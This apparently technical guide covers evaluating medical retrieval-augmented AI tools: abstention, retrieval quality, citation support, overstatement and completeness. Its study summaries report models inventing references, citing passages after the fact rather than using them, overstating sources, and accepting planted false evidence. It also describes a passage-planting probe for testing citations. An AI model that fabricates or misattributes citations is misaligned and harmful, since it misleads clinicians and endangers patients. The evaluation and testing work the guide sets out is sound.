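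Buyers should compare two tools at the same coverage. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) makes this point about research methods, and it applies equally to products. If one vendor reports 2% error and another 10%, the first vendor's tool may just refuse more often. When a tool has an adjustable threshold, the tester can set it to match the other tool's coverage and then compare the errors.

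The confidence score should come from the evidence check. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that a model's stated confidence is unreliable. Large models tended to give wrong answers when the evidence was insufficient, while small ones abstained or erred even when it was sufficient. Telling a model to say "I don't know" is therefore a weak safeguard on its own.

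Abdaljalil and colleagues base their confidence score on how well the evidence supports each part of a scientific claim or question. Their system splits the claim or question into conditions, marks the critical ones, and uses an entailment checker to compare each condition with the evidence. Each condition's margin is its strongest support score minus its strongest contradiction score. Six language models tested on PubMedQA and SciFact, a set of scientific claims, differed only modestly in overall accuracy. Withholding low-confidence answers substantially reduced error while still leaving a moderate share of items answered.

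The method's confidence score would be unsafe in a clinical tool because it is the largest margin among the critical conditions, whether for or against. On PubMedQA, one supported critical condition is enough for a "yes" if the evidence contradicts none of the others. Strong evidence on the dose of drug A could therefore let an answer pass the confidence threshold even with no evidence on duration. A clinical tool should apply the threshold to each claim, or use the lowest score among the claims the doctor needs.

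### What retrieval fixes

How often a tool has to decline depends on how well it searches. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* measured this with 100 questions from real patients and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing examination. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B each answered all 200 questions twice, once with 16 retrieved passages and once without. Eighteen medical experts then made 80,502 judgments about the passages, citations and 800 answers.

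Only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant, meaning they at least partly supported a statement that a good answer needed. For 31% of questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. A tool using that search could give an evidence-based answer to at most 69% of the questions and would be correct to decline the rest.

The models also used the passages poorly. Of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited, 41% were relevant, and it cited 49% of the relevant passages available to it. For Llama, the figures were 43% and 28%. Of Llama's references, 37.8% did not come from the retrieved passages, and the researchers could not verify 77.2% of these. Some had invented titles or authors. Developers can prevent invented references by letting the tool cite only documents in its index.

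With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers without factual errors fell from 68% to 62%. That is a difference of 12 answers out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately on factual accuracy, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

Some of the errors came directly from the retrieved passages. Answering from training alone, GPT-4o correctly classified a level of 28 ng/mL of the hormone prolactin as normal. With retrieval, it classified the same level as abnormal, apparently because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 that did not fit the case. An entailment checker could label that claim as supported. It can catch the mismatch only if the claim includes its context, including the kind of patient the limit applies to.

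The researchers then added two steps that a developer could copy. A filter removed passages it classified as irrelevant, and the system used the model's first answer as a new search query. Together they improved Llama's accuracy by up to 12 percentage points on one of five examination sets. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 3.4 and 6.6 points on the two hardest sets but did not improve on the other three. The filter identified only about 66% of the relevant passages even after training on the experts' labels, so it may discard a warning that the answer needs.

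Both language models are now old, and current ones may select evidence better. But the passage relevance figures depend on the search system, MedCPT, rather than the language model. MedCPT was the most common search system in the 29 medical RAG papers that the researchers surveyed.

Finding relevant passages is not enough when they disagree. In *When Evidence Contradicts*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) asked five language models six standard questions about each of 1,476 medicines, such as how to take it and what side effects it has. The models answered from sets of five abstracts, published between 1975 and 2025 and retrieved from PubMed, a large index of medical papers. Each set contained either the closest matches to the question, the abstracts that contradicted one another most, or those that contradicted one another least.

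Javadi and colleagues compared each answer with official Australian patient information using ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words. They report that the score fell by 18.2% on average when the most contradictory abstracts replaced the closest matches, but their scores for each model show a fall of about 12%. The score also fell by about 9% when the least contradictory abstracts replaced the closest matches, so contradiction explains perhaps a quarter of the drop. The rest probably arose because the replacement abstracts fitted the questions less well.

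A shared-word score can't show whether an answer was clinically right, because opposite instructions such as "take with food" and "do not take with food" share most of their words. The study also varied how much the abstracts disagreed and did not test their age separately, so it doesn't show how much harm old abstracts do by themselves.

In its data, about half or more of the abstracts from 2010 to 2025 had a high contradiction score, a larger share than in earlier decades. Part of this increase may be an artefact, because the score depends on the single most contradictory pair of sentences and newer abstracts tend to be longer. Even so, a developer is unlikely to remove the conflicts by limiting searches to recent papers.

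The tool therefore needs a rule for a claim that one passage supports and another contradicts. Abdaljalil and colleagues label such a claim as contradicted whenever the contradiction score passes its threshold, which is a sensible default. If one source formally replaces the other, the tool should use the newer one. If both are current, it should give both findings with their dates and patient populations rather than pick whichever ranked higher.

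### When the source itself is wrong

All these checks rely on current, relevant passages being safe to follow. If the current guideline on drug A misprints the dose as 2,500 mg instead of 250 mg and the answer repeats it, the checker labels the claim as backed and the support rate is 100%, even though following the guideline would put the patient at risk.

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested how language models behave when the evidence is false. They began with 203 questions from systematic reviews, each with reports of the trials needed to answer it. They replaced the treatment in both the questions and the reports with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. This produced 809 test items, including trials that appeared to show benefits from heroin or mustard gas. Nine language models had to answer whether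 the outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment, or that they were uncertain.

Without the trial reports, the models often chose "uncertain". With the reports, they mostly accepted the false evidence and answered much as they had for the real treatment. For the toxic substances, up to 80% of the models' written reasoning showed no sign that anything was wrong. Neither larger models nor one trained on medical text did clearly better.

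Warnings in the prompt helped little. When Mo and colleagues told the models to be sceptical, replacing the real treatment with a false one raised each model's average rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points. They also tested two small models with a separate model that flagged suspicious evidence, and by showing each model the answer it had given without the evidence. Both remedies made the models slightly more cautious, but the models still tended to follow the reports. The researchers conclude that a lasting fix probably requires changes to how developers train models.

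A tool that searches medical journals is unlikely to find a trial of mustard gas as a treatment, but it may well find a misprinted dose or a fraudulent trial, which are harder to notice. A model that accepts a poison as a treatment will probably accept a tenfold dosing error too, although the study did not test this. The study used models such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so developers should repeat the test on the model in their own product.

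Instructing the model to favor its training over the evidence would not solve the problem. Doctors want the tool to follow trial evidence on new drugs, but a model cannot distinguish a made-up drug name from the name of a drug approved last month. Mo and colleagues leave open when a model should follow the evidence and when it should reject it.

A requirement can still set a boundary between reporting a finding and making a recommendation. The tool may report anything in a retrieved source. Before it recommends a treatment or dose, a separate program should compare the recommendation with a maintained reference, such as the approved drug label, and check the source for retractions and corrections. The model that writes the answer must not be able to override the result. With the misprint, the program would find that the label gives 250 mg, a tenth of the guideline's 2,500 mg. The tool would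 then withhold the recommendation, show the doctor both figures with their sources, and send the passage to the developer for correction.

This check will sometimes be wrong, because a new guideline may have good reasons to depart from an older label. It needs three possible results: agreement, conflict, and no entry in the reference. If there is no entry, the tool should show a notice that it could not check the dose. Treating a missing entry as a conflict would repeat the false alarms that gaps in the knowledge graph caused in MedRAGChecker. To test the check, the developer can plant passages with changed doses, missing warnings or retracted trials in a private copy of the index. The developer should count how many of these passages reach the doctor as recommendations, and how often the check blocks a genuine change in practice.

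## Checking that each citation supports its claim

A tool that withholds unsupported claims can still cite the wrong reference for a supported one. A doctor who opens that reference and finds nothing about the claim has wasted time and cannot tell whether the claim is safe to rely on. The developer therefore has to test each claim together with its citation.

The table below lists six checks, from easiest to hardest, and applies them to the invented answer about drug A. It leaves out the claim that the kidneys clear most of the drug unchanged, because that claim has no citation.

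| Check | "250 mg twice a day", citing passage 1 | "Seven days is long enough", citing passage 3 | "Safe with most blood-pressure tablets", citing passage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Existence: the reference is real | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2. Retrieval: the search fetched this passage for this answer | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 3. Support: the passage backs the claim | Pass | Depends on how much of the source the checker sees | Pass |
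| 4. Subject: the passage concerns the same drug, disease and kind of patient | Pass | Fail: the trial tested drug B | Pass |
| 5. Strength: the claim goes no further than the passage | Pass | Not run, because the subject is wrong | Fail: the potassium test is missing |
| 6. Use: the model relied on the passage | Unknown without a second run | Unknown without a second run | Unknown without a second run |

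The support rate for this answer was 50%. After the first five checks, only the dose claim can be shown as written.

### Whether the reference exists and the search fetched it

Commercial models that search the web still cite pages that probably never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web links cited by ten models and research agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They counted a link as hallucinated if the page did not load and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy. Between 3% and 13% of links met this definition, depending on the model. Agents that run many searches and write long reports had a pooled rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for models that search and answer in one step, but a single Google agent accounts for most of that gap.

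Medicine was one of the weaker subjects. In a second set of questions, written by experts in 32 fields, 5.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's healthcare and medicine links did not load, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 17.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures include real pages that have since moved or disappeared, so they are not fabrication rates. All three models now have successors.

Rao and colleagues call their hallucination rates lower bounds, which is doubtful because the archive has no copies of some real pages. A dead link to one of those pages looks invented, which raises the measured rate.

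They also gave three models a small program, urlhealth, that checks whether a link works, so the models could replace bad links before finishing an answer. The paper reports that non-working links fell below 1% for all three, but it also says 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final citations were likely invented links, which contradicts the first figure. The improvement is large under either figure. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the program but kept proposing links the program had flagged. Developers should therefore have ordinary software delete failed references rather than leave the decision to the model.

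Testing web addresses works less well for journals, because academic publishers often block automated requests. Depending on the model, 6.6% to 17.0% of the links in the expert set returned a "forbidden" code, mostly from publishers' sites. Rao and colleagues didn't count these as failures. A medical tool can instead look up the paper's PubMed number or its DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign. The software should then compare the title, authors and year on record with those in the citation, since a made-up title can appear with a real identifier.

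A real reference may still come from outside the search results, because a model can cite a famous trial from its training data. To catch such references, the developer stores the identifier and text of every passage given to the model, and software compares each citation with that list. The software has to match the exact passage and edition. If it matched only the paper, it would accept a citation even when the search had retrieved a different paragraph.

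Second-hand citations fail this check, and they probably should. If the retrieved guideline mentions a trial and the model cites the trial, the model had only the guideline's one-sentence description of it to work from, so the tool should cite the guideline.

Buyers can't run the retrieval check without the vendor's logs, but dead links give indirect evidence of whether a tool retrieved its sources. In the study by Rao and colleagues, every dead link from four OpenAI models was also missing from the archive, which suggests that the models made up addresses instead of copying them from search results. About two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's research agent had once worked, which is consistent with an outdated search index.

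All three citations in the kidney answer pass both checks, including the one to a source about the wrong drug. The checks confirm only that the cited sources exist and that the doctor can open them.

### Whether the passage backs the claim

Ma, Chu and Fuhr (2026), in *VERICITE*, tested citation support on 500 questions from BioASQ, a long-running contest in biomedical question answering. Their system fetched abstracts from PubMed, and four language models wrote answers with a citation in the text. An entailment checker then compared each cited sentence with its source. Only 27% to 41% of the pairs passed when the models received three or five abstracts, and the rate fell further with more. (*VERICITE* calls this property citation faithfulness, but what it measures is citation support.)

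Poor search doesn't explain the result, because when Ma and colleagues gave the models the documents that the contest's experts had picked as correct, the answers improved but the citations hardly did. The models may be bad at attaching citations. The strictness of the test could also account for some of the result. If a sentence combines one fact from each of two abstracts, a checker that takes the abstracts one at a time records two failures because neither supports the whole sentence, even though a doctor who read both would find the sentence supported.

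Citations often support only part of a claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked fourteen models to follow every clinical claim with a short quotation copied word for word from the source. The sources were four US guidelines on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. GPT-4o-mini wrote the 222 questions from sections of those guidelines, so the guidelines always contained an answer. Software checked that each quotation appeared in the cited section, allowing for differences in formatting and an ellipsis in the middle. A judge model then received the question, claim and quotation, and classified the quotation as supporting all, part or none of the claim.

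| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | At least partly backed | Fully backed | Fully backed after a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

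Claude Opus 5 almost never quoted irrelevant text, but it wrote sentences that claimed more than the quotation supported. For example, a sentence might specify a drug, a dose and a type of patient when the quotation covered only the dose. Zhang and colleagues report that longer claims only partly explain this. They then searched the guideline sections that each model had read for quotations that would support the whole claim. For nearly half of Opus 5's claims, those sections contained adequate evidence, but the model had quoted too little of it.

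These were favourable conditions, with questions built to fit four well-organised documents. A tool that searches millions of papers will probably do worse.

Wu and colleagues published another audit, SourceCheckup, in 2025. It used a judge model to compare answers to medical questions with the web sources they cited. According to Zhang and colleagues, it found that half or more of the answers were not fully supported. That figure counts whole answers, so it can't be compared with a rate for single claims. If an answer has ten claims and each independently has a 95% chance of being supported, the chance that all ten are supported is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise the same tool as having 95% of its claims supported or 60% of its answers fully supported.

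The developer should split sentences into claims before checking them, and when a claim cites two passages, the checker should assess them together. A partly supported claim should count as a failure, which the tool can often fix by dividing the sentence or adding a second citation. Because checkers make mistakes, someone has to compare a sample of their labels with expert labels before anyone relies on the rate of supported claims.

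Word-for-word quotations are useful because a doctor can read one line in a few seconds, but they can easily leave out an important qualification. In the kidney case, "patients can take it with most blood-pressure tablets" is an exact quotation from passage 2 and fully supports the claim, but the potassium warning comes right after it. The checker should read the surrounding passage, and the display should show enough of it for the doctor to see the warning.

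The verdict on the claim about seven days also depends on how much of the paper the checker receives. Passage 3 includes the text "seven days of treatment cured as many infections as fourteen", but the paper's title is what names drug B. A checker that receives only the paragraph cannot tell that the trial tested a different drug, and it may well label the claim as backed.

### Whether it is about the right drug, disease and patient

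*Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) gives its name to an error in which a tool presents clinical evidence about one drug as evidence about another. Such an answer can pass the usual automated checks because every claim comes from a real document.

Caruzzo and colleagues built a benchmark that varied the conditions in a controlled way and tested thirteen models on it. Under the most adverse conditions, the models made the error in 8% to 87% of cases. The rate reached 86.7% among models with extra medical training, and they conclude that specialising a model in medicine makes the problem worse. A buyer shouldn't treat training on medical literature as a safeguard against this error.

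A stress test doesn't measure how often the error happens in ordinary use. Caruzzo and colleagues offer hospitals a better guide because they studied a deployed RAG system, where they found the error in 7.8% of 740 drug-disease pairs, or about 58. The rate was 13.6% for recently approved drugs, likely because few papers exist on a new drug and the search fills the list with papers on related drugs. These figures come from one system, and rates elsewhere could be quite different, but 7.8% is far too high for questions about treatment.

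Removing the passages that models misattribute only partly solves the problem. When Caruzzo and colleagues removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents, the misattribution disappeared completely and the models made up evidence instead. This is arguably progress, since no passage supports an invented finding and the support check can catch it, but the tool still needs to be able to decline to answer.

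One proposed remedy is to check that the cited evidence applies to the drug in the question. Measured against human labels, this check had a precision of 97.0% (97 of every 100 citations it flagged were real errors) and a recall of 98.7% (it found nearly all the errors). The check's inventors produced these figures themselves, and precision tends to drop on a tool that makes the error less often. Still, the check did much better than entailment checkers usually do on medical claims, perhaps because comparing two drug names is easier than judging an argument.

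A developer can extend the idea to diseases and patients. Software extracts the drug, disease and patient group from the question, the claim and the source, including the source's title, abstract and methods, and then compares them. It converts brand names of drugs to generic ones first. For diseases, it allows some broader and narrower terms to match. Patient groups are harder to compare, but some criteria are numeric and can be checked with arithmetic. For example, passage 1 covers an eGFR between 15 and 30, which includes this woman's 25, whereas a trial in patients with an eGFR between 30 and 60 would not.

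A finding about a class of drugs may not apply to every drug in that class. The check should therefore be able to return "unclear" as well as "match" and "mismatch", and the doctor should see a note when the result is unclear.

When a citation doesn't support a claim, the tool could revise the claim to match the source instead of deleting it. For example, it could write, "I found no trial of how long to treat with drug A. In a trial of drug B, a related drug, seven days worked as well as fourteen." The doctor can then decide whether to extrapolate from drug B to drug A.

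Comparing names alone won't catch every mismatch. A study can involve the right drug and patients but measure a different outcome, such as a laboratory value when the claim is about survival. Comparing outcomes as well would catch some of these mismatches.

### Whether the claim is stronger than the source

Even with the right passage about the right drug, the answer can claim more than the passage does. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, call this citation laundering. They sort it into five kinds, with these examples among others:

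| Kind | What the source supports | Overstated claim |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | Use of the epilepsy drug valproate in pregnancy is associated with up to a 40% risk of neurodevelopmental disorders in the child | Its use results in that risk |
| Certainty | Men may have been more susceptible to a plague in 1361–1362 | Men were more susceptible |
| Scope | One drug was not superior to another for prolonged convulsive seizures in children | It was not superior in patients with such seizures |
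| Date | New Jersey had nine casinos as of 2019 | It has nine now |
| Number | Each Ebola case typically infects 1.5 to 2.0 other people | Each case infects 2.0 |

Two things are associated if they occur together, even if neither causes the other. If a drug causes an outcome, a doctor can act on that by stopping the drug, but an association may have another explanation, such as the illness that led to the prescription. The overstated claim about valproate may well be true, but this source doesn't establish it, and Wang and colleagues told their annotators to ignore what they knew from elsewhere.

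To find out whether automatic judges notice the difference, they built 198 pairs of claims. Both claims in a pair cite the same passage, and one is accurate while the other is slightly too strong. A judge passes if it gives the accurate claim the higher support score:

violation rate = pairs in which the overstated claim scores at least as high as the accurate one ÷ all pairs

The judges were four models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash. They failed on 47.2% of pairs when asked the usual question of whether the passage supports the claim, and on 24.5% when told to consider how strong a claim the passage could justify.

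These percentages show that a checker with a good score for support can still be almost unable to detect when a claim is stronger than its source. They don't show how often clinical tools overstate their sources, because Wang and colleagues picked passages with a clear boundary to overstep, and many have nothing to do with medicine. A tie also counts as a failure, so a judge that rejects both claims fails the pair even though it has let nothing dangerous through.

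This partial fix seems to require only asking the judge whether the passage justifies the claim exactly as worded. The violation rate was 24.5% whether or not the instructions also listed the five kinds of overstatement. It was 50.9% when the instructions told the judge to look at irrelevant qualities such as clear writing.

A simple program that looks for lost words did about as well as the models, at 23.2%. It lowers the score when "may" becomes "will" or a range becomes one number. Wang and colleagues had tuned it to the same five kinds of error, so it would probably do worse on new material, and it still failed on 43.6% of the pairs about dates. But it costs almost nothing to run, and a developer can use it alongside a judge model.

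In their longer instructions, Wang and colleagues also ask the judge to write the strongest claim that the passage justifies. A tool could show that claim instead of the original, although they didn't test how well such repairs work.

The step that splits an answer into claims must not change their meaning. Ji and colleagues instruct their splitting model to keep words such as "may" and "likely" in each claim. If splitting turns "may cause" into "causes", the checker will test a claim that the tool never made. Turning "causes" into "may cause" is worse, because the checker could then miss an overstatement in the original answer.

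In the kidney answer, this check catches the missing potassium test, which the support rate missed. An ordinary entailment checker accepts the claim about blood-pressure tablets, but a judge that assesses whether the passage justifies such unconditional advice should reject it.

That works only because the warning and the permission are in the same passage. If the potassium finding had been in a different paper, every citation in the answer could pass the check even though the warning was missing. *Position* (2025), a paper on retrieval-based systems as medical communicators, describes a similar problem with questions about the risks of an operation. A search engine would lead the patient to pages that weigh risks against benefits, but a generated answer often includes only the risks. Such an answer can mislead the patient even when each statement is accurate and well cited.

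### Whether the model used the passage

All the checks so far compare texts. Citation faithfulness depends on how the model produced the answer, which the finished text doesn't reveal. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking for the capital of Germany, with a model that learned the answer in training. If a retrieved passage states that Berlin is the capital, the model may take the answer from the passage, or it may answer from memory and then cite the passage because the passage matches, which the paper calls post-rationalization. The reader sees the same sentence and citation in both cases.

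Under one definition, a citation is faithful if the passage was among those retrieved, supports the statement and causally influenced it. The other checks can't test for that influence. Tools that add references to finished text can't meet this condition. If the model writes its citations along with the text, a tester has to alter the passages and see how the output changes.

Wallat and colleagues devised a planting probe that does this:

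1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages, with citations.
2. The tester copies a few cited words from the answer, typically a name such as "Emperor Penguin".
3. The tester adds those words to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for them. The addition contains no evidence, only the words.
4. The model answers the question again.
5. The tester looks at whether the model now cites the altered passage for the same statement.

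If it does, the citation has probably followed matching words and not evidence.

The probe used Command R+, a model Cohere built for RAG, and real search queries that Wikipedia can answer. The model repeated the same statement in 63% to 70% of cases. When the statement's words had been added to a random passage, the model cited that passage 12% of the time (116 of 936). It did so 57% of the time when they had been added to a passage it had rated as relevant but never cited, and 55% of the time when they had been added to a passage it had cited for another statement.

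The citations didn't depend on word matching alone, since the random passages received fewer of them. A passage on the right topic that contained the right words was often cited whether or not it stated the fact. This is a problem in medicine, where a search returns several passages on the same topic that mention the same drugs and doses.

In their abstract, Wallat and colleagues describe the result as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, which overstates the evidence. The 57% is how often the model cited a planted passage, not the share of its normal citations that were unfaithful. The model could have used the original passage properly and cited the altered one as well. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that adding words also changes the input, so the model may produce the second answer differently from the first. A tool that doesn't cite the planted passages could still be unfaithful,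 because it might answer from memory and choose its citations more carefully. The experiment covered one model and no medical questions, though researchers have since used the probe on agents trained by reward.

In the kidney case, a tester could add "250 mg twice a day" to the end of passage 3, the trial of drug B, and ask again. If the tool then cites passage 3 for the dose of drug A, users can't rely on its citations to show where a dose came from.

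A more direct test is to change the evidence. If the relevant information in the cited passage changes, the statement should change too, or the model should use a different source. Wallat and colleagues list this as another condition of faithfulness but didn't test it. The tester makes a private copy of the index in which passage 1 gives 125 mg instead of 250 mg. If the answer still gives 250 mg and cites passage 1, the number came from the model's training or from another passage.

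Following the altered passage doesn't make a model safe. Mo and colleagues found that models readily accept false medical evidence, and a model that copied every misprint would get full marks for faithfulness. The separate comparison of doses with the drug label is still necessary, however faithful the citations are.

### Whether a clinician needs that last property

If a claim passes the first five checks, the doctor has a real passage that covers the right drug and patient and justifies the claim as worded. For a single prescription, it seems to make no difference to the patient whether the model took the dose from the passage or produced it from training and found the passage later. Doctors also look up guidelines to confirm doses they already know.

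The case for letting a tool answer from memory and then find a supporting citation is weaker when the tool will answer thousands of questions over several years. When a new guideline halves a dose, a tool that reads its sources changes its answer once the new edition is in the index. A tool that answers from memory keeps giving the old dose. If the old edition is still in the index, the tool can find a matching passage there, and the claim will pass the other checks.

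Searching for citations after writing the answer also tends to favor passages that agree with it over passages that disagree. The rule that no current passage may contradict a claim helps somewhat, but only if the search retrieved the contrary passage. Warnings can be lost for the same reason, since a model that takes the dose from memory may leave out the conditions stated in the source.

The tool should run the first five checks on every answer and hold back any claim that fails. Testing the sixth, faithfulness, on every answer would take too much computation because each probe requires generating the answer again, and a doctor could do little with the result. The developer should instead test faithfulness on a sample of questions before release and whenever the model or citation method changes, giving priority to questions where a guideline has recently changed. If the tool keeps giving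 the old dose after the passage has changed, the developer should not release it, even if every citation in the sample passes the other five checks.

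## Setting limits on answer length and omission

A tool can pass checks on its claims and citations more easily by writing less, so a developer who runs only those checks will favour short answers. Checking only how much an answer covers will favour long ones. Short and long answers can both harm a patient, so a specification has to limit both length and omission.

### How errors add up in long answers

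Suppose each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong. The chance that an answer with n claims contains at least one error is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with 5 claims has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 20 claims has a 33% chance. These figures assume that errors are independent. Often they aren't, because one outdated passage can make several claims wrong. If errors always came in groups of four, 20-claim answers would still average 0.4 errors each, but only 10% of them would contain any. Clustering therefore reduces the number of answers with errors but increases the number of errors in each of those answers. The average number of errors still grows with length unless the error rate per claim falls.

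Long answers also take longer to check. At two minutes per reference, a clinician would need 10 minutes to check five separately cited claims and 40 minutes to check twenty, and few have that long for one question.

Short answers can omit information that clinicians need. In the invented kidney case, the single sentence "Give 250 mg of drug A twice a day" would have a perfect support rate even though it omits the potassium warning, any alternative drug and the fact that evidence on duration is missing.

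### Measuring completeness beside support

The support rate is a measure of precision. With a list of the points that a safe answer needs, a tester can also measure recall, called completeness here:

completeness = needed points covered ÷ all needed points

An unsupported claim can't count as covering a point. Suppose clinicians decide that a safe answer to the kidney question needs these eight points:

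1. The dose is 250 mg twice a day at her level of kidney function.
2. That is half the usual dose.
3. The search found no trial of how long to treat with drug A.
4. Seven days worked as well as fourteen for drug B, a related drug.
5. Patients can take drug A with most blood-pressure tablets.
6. Potassium rose to a dangerous level in one patient in twelve.
7. She needs a potassium test on day three.
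8. There is another antibiotic to use if her potassium is high.

One tool gives only the dose and the fact that it is half the usual one. Another writes 20 claims, drawing on more passages. F1 combines the two rates into one score:

F1 = 2 × support rate × completeness ÷ (support rate + completeness)

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 2 of 2 | 18 of 20 |
| Support rate | 100% | 90% |
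| Needed points covered | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Completeness | 25% | 87.5% |
| F1 | 40% | 89% |

The short answer scores higher on support rate alone. The long answer scores higher on F1, but F1 gives every point the same weight. If the one point missing from the long answer is the potassium test, the answer still scores 89% and the woman goes home without the test. The developer should therefore report the two rates separately and fail any answer that omits a critical warning, whatever its F1.

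### How clinicians write the list of needed points

The completeness figure is only as good as the list behind it. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, describe a careful way to write one. Fourteen clinicians from seven Chinese hospitals built the benchmark under these rules:

1. Each criterion describes one thing that an answer should or should not do.
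2. Its weight reflects clinical importance and the harm an error could cause, regardless of how many words the point takes.
3. Every medical claim links to a passage in an approved source, and a clinician confirms that the passage applies to the patient.
4. The wording matches the certainty of the evidence, so "suggestive of" and "diagnostic of" are different criteria.
5. Independent reviewers settle disputes.

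An answer earns a share of the available points, but a single safety-critical error reduces its score to zero. Zhao and colleagues tested ten AI systems, including OpenEvidence, on 365 real laboratory reports. On average, the systems earned 77% of the points for identifying the relevant findings but only 16% of those for recommending what to do next. They averaged 95.5% for avoiding listed critical errors. A tester who counted only errors would have rated these answers highly, although they lacked most of the advice the clinicians wanted.

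The 16% may be too harsh because the lists relied mostly on Chinese guidelines, so an answer based on equivalent foreign guidance could lose points. The researchers also did not measure how physicians would score on the same reports.

Clinicians disagree about which points are essential to an answer. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025) presents ArchEHR-QA, a set of 134 patient questions matched to hospital notes. Annotators labelled each sentence in the notes as essential to the answer, supplementary or not relevant. Reviewing clinicians agreed with 77.1% of the 3,450 labels, and a second reviewer agreed with 84.7% of the revised labels. In both rounds, the most common change was from essential to supplementary. Reviewers could see the existing labels, so clinicians who couldn't see them would probably agree less often.

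Physicians also disagree about whether an answer has covered a point. Zhao and colleagues compared each of three physicians' judgments with those of the other two, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa ranged from 0.48 to 0.69 for whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly to the patient.

Two clinicians should separately list the essential and supplementary points before they see any answer from the tool. If either marks a warning as essential, it counts as essential, because an extra sentence usually does less harm than a missed danger. A third clinician can settle other disagreements. The tester can then report completeness for the essential points alone and for all points together.

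### Accurate answers that mislead

A list that follows the wording of the question will miss whatever the question takes for granted. *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (Wong, Ali and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in patients' searches. The position paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML and cited earlier on answers that give an operation's risks without its benefits, reports results from 178 queries to Google's AI Overview and the AI search engine Perplexity.

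Some of the queries concerned 13 diagnoses that the medical literature largely treats as controversial. Every answer mentioned the controversy when the query was only the condition's name, but only 56% of Google's answers and 69% of Perplexity's did when the query was about its symptoms. The rest listed the symptoms without mentioning that the condition's existence is disputed.

Wong and colleagues also asked about the complications of 28 medical procedures. Only 4% of Google's answers and 5% of Perplexity's included statistics on how often complications occur. Only 6% and 10% mentioned benefits, which were left out even when the sources stressed that they outweighed small risks. In separate queries, the researchers asked why each procedure was safe and why it was dangerous. The two sets of cited pages overlapped little, averaging 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity on a scale where 1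 means identical sets.

An answer can also mislead by omitting a fact that appears on the page it cites. One answer about double mastectomy, the removal of both breasts, correctly cited a page for the statement that many patients choose it to keep cancer from returning. It omitted the fact, on the same page, that the operation prevents cancer no better than less invasive surgery, except in patients with certain genetic mutations.

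These percentages may not carry over to clinical tools. Wong and colleagues wrote the queries from templates designed to expose the problem, and GPT-4o labelled the answers, of which the researchers checked a sample. They also consider the objection that a tool should return only what the user asked for, since someone who asks about complications may already know the benefits. They reply that people tend to search for what they already believe, and that the public needs more context than expert users.

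The objection is stronger for a surgeon asking about a familiar operation than for an emergency physician, whose questions mostly fall outside their specialty. But even the surgeon needs to know complication rates to advise a patient. The list of needed points should therefore include anything that would change the question. In the kidney case, the doctor asked about dose, duration and interactions, so a list limited to those topics would leave out the alternative antibiotic.

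### What a fixed word limit does

The simplest way to control length is a fixed cap. ArchEHR-QA, a task in which systems answer a patient's question from hospital notes and cite numbered sentences, limits answers to 75 words, or about five sentences. *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes the same limit in the latest edition. A cap makes systems easier to compare because none can raise its score by writing more.

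The limit is tight for this material. An average excerpt has 381 words in 25.7 sentences, of which 6.6 are essential. Quoting all the essential sentences would take about 98 words if they are of average length. *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovács, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) describes a system that copied sentences word for word to prevent invented content, but often had to summarise the result to fit the limit. In the paper's example, the shortened answer replaces one copied sentence with "See also" and the sentence's number. That sentence was irrelevant to the question, but the same step could replace a warning with a number that few readers would look up.

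Systems working under the same cap differed widely in what they covered. *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) reports that the baseline, the language model Llama 3.3, cited only 32.8% of the essential sentences, although 65.3% of the sentences it cited were essential. The winning team cited 72.0% of the essential sentences, and 49.6% of the sentences it cited were essential. The cap therefore doesn't explain all of the baseline's omissions. But these scores count citations, and an answer can cite a sentence without conveying what it contains.

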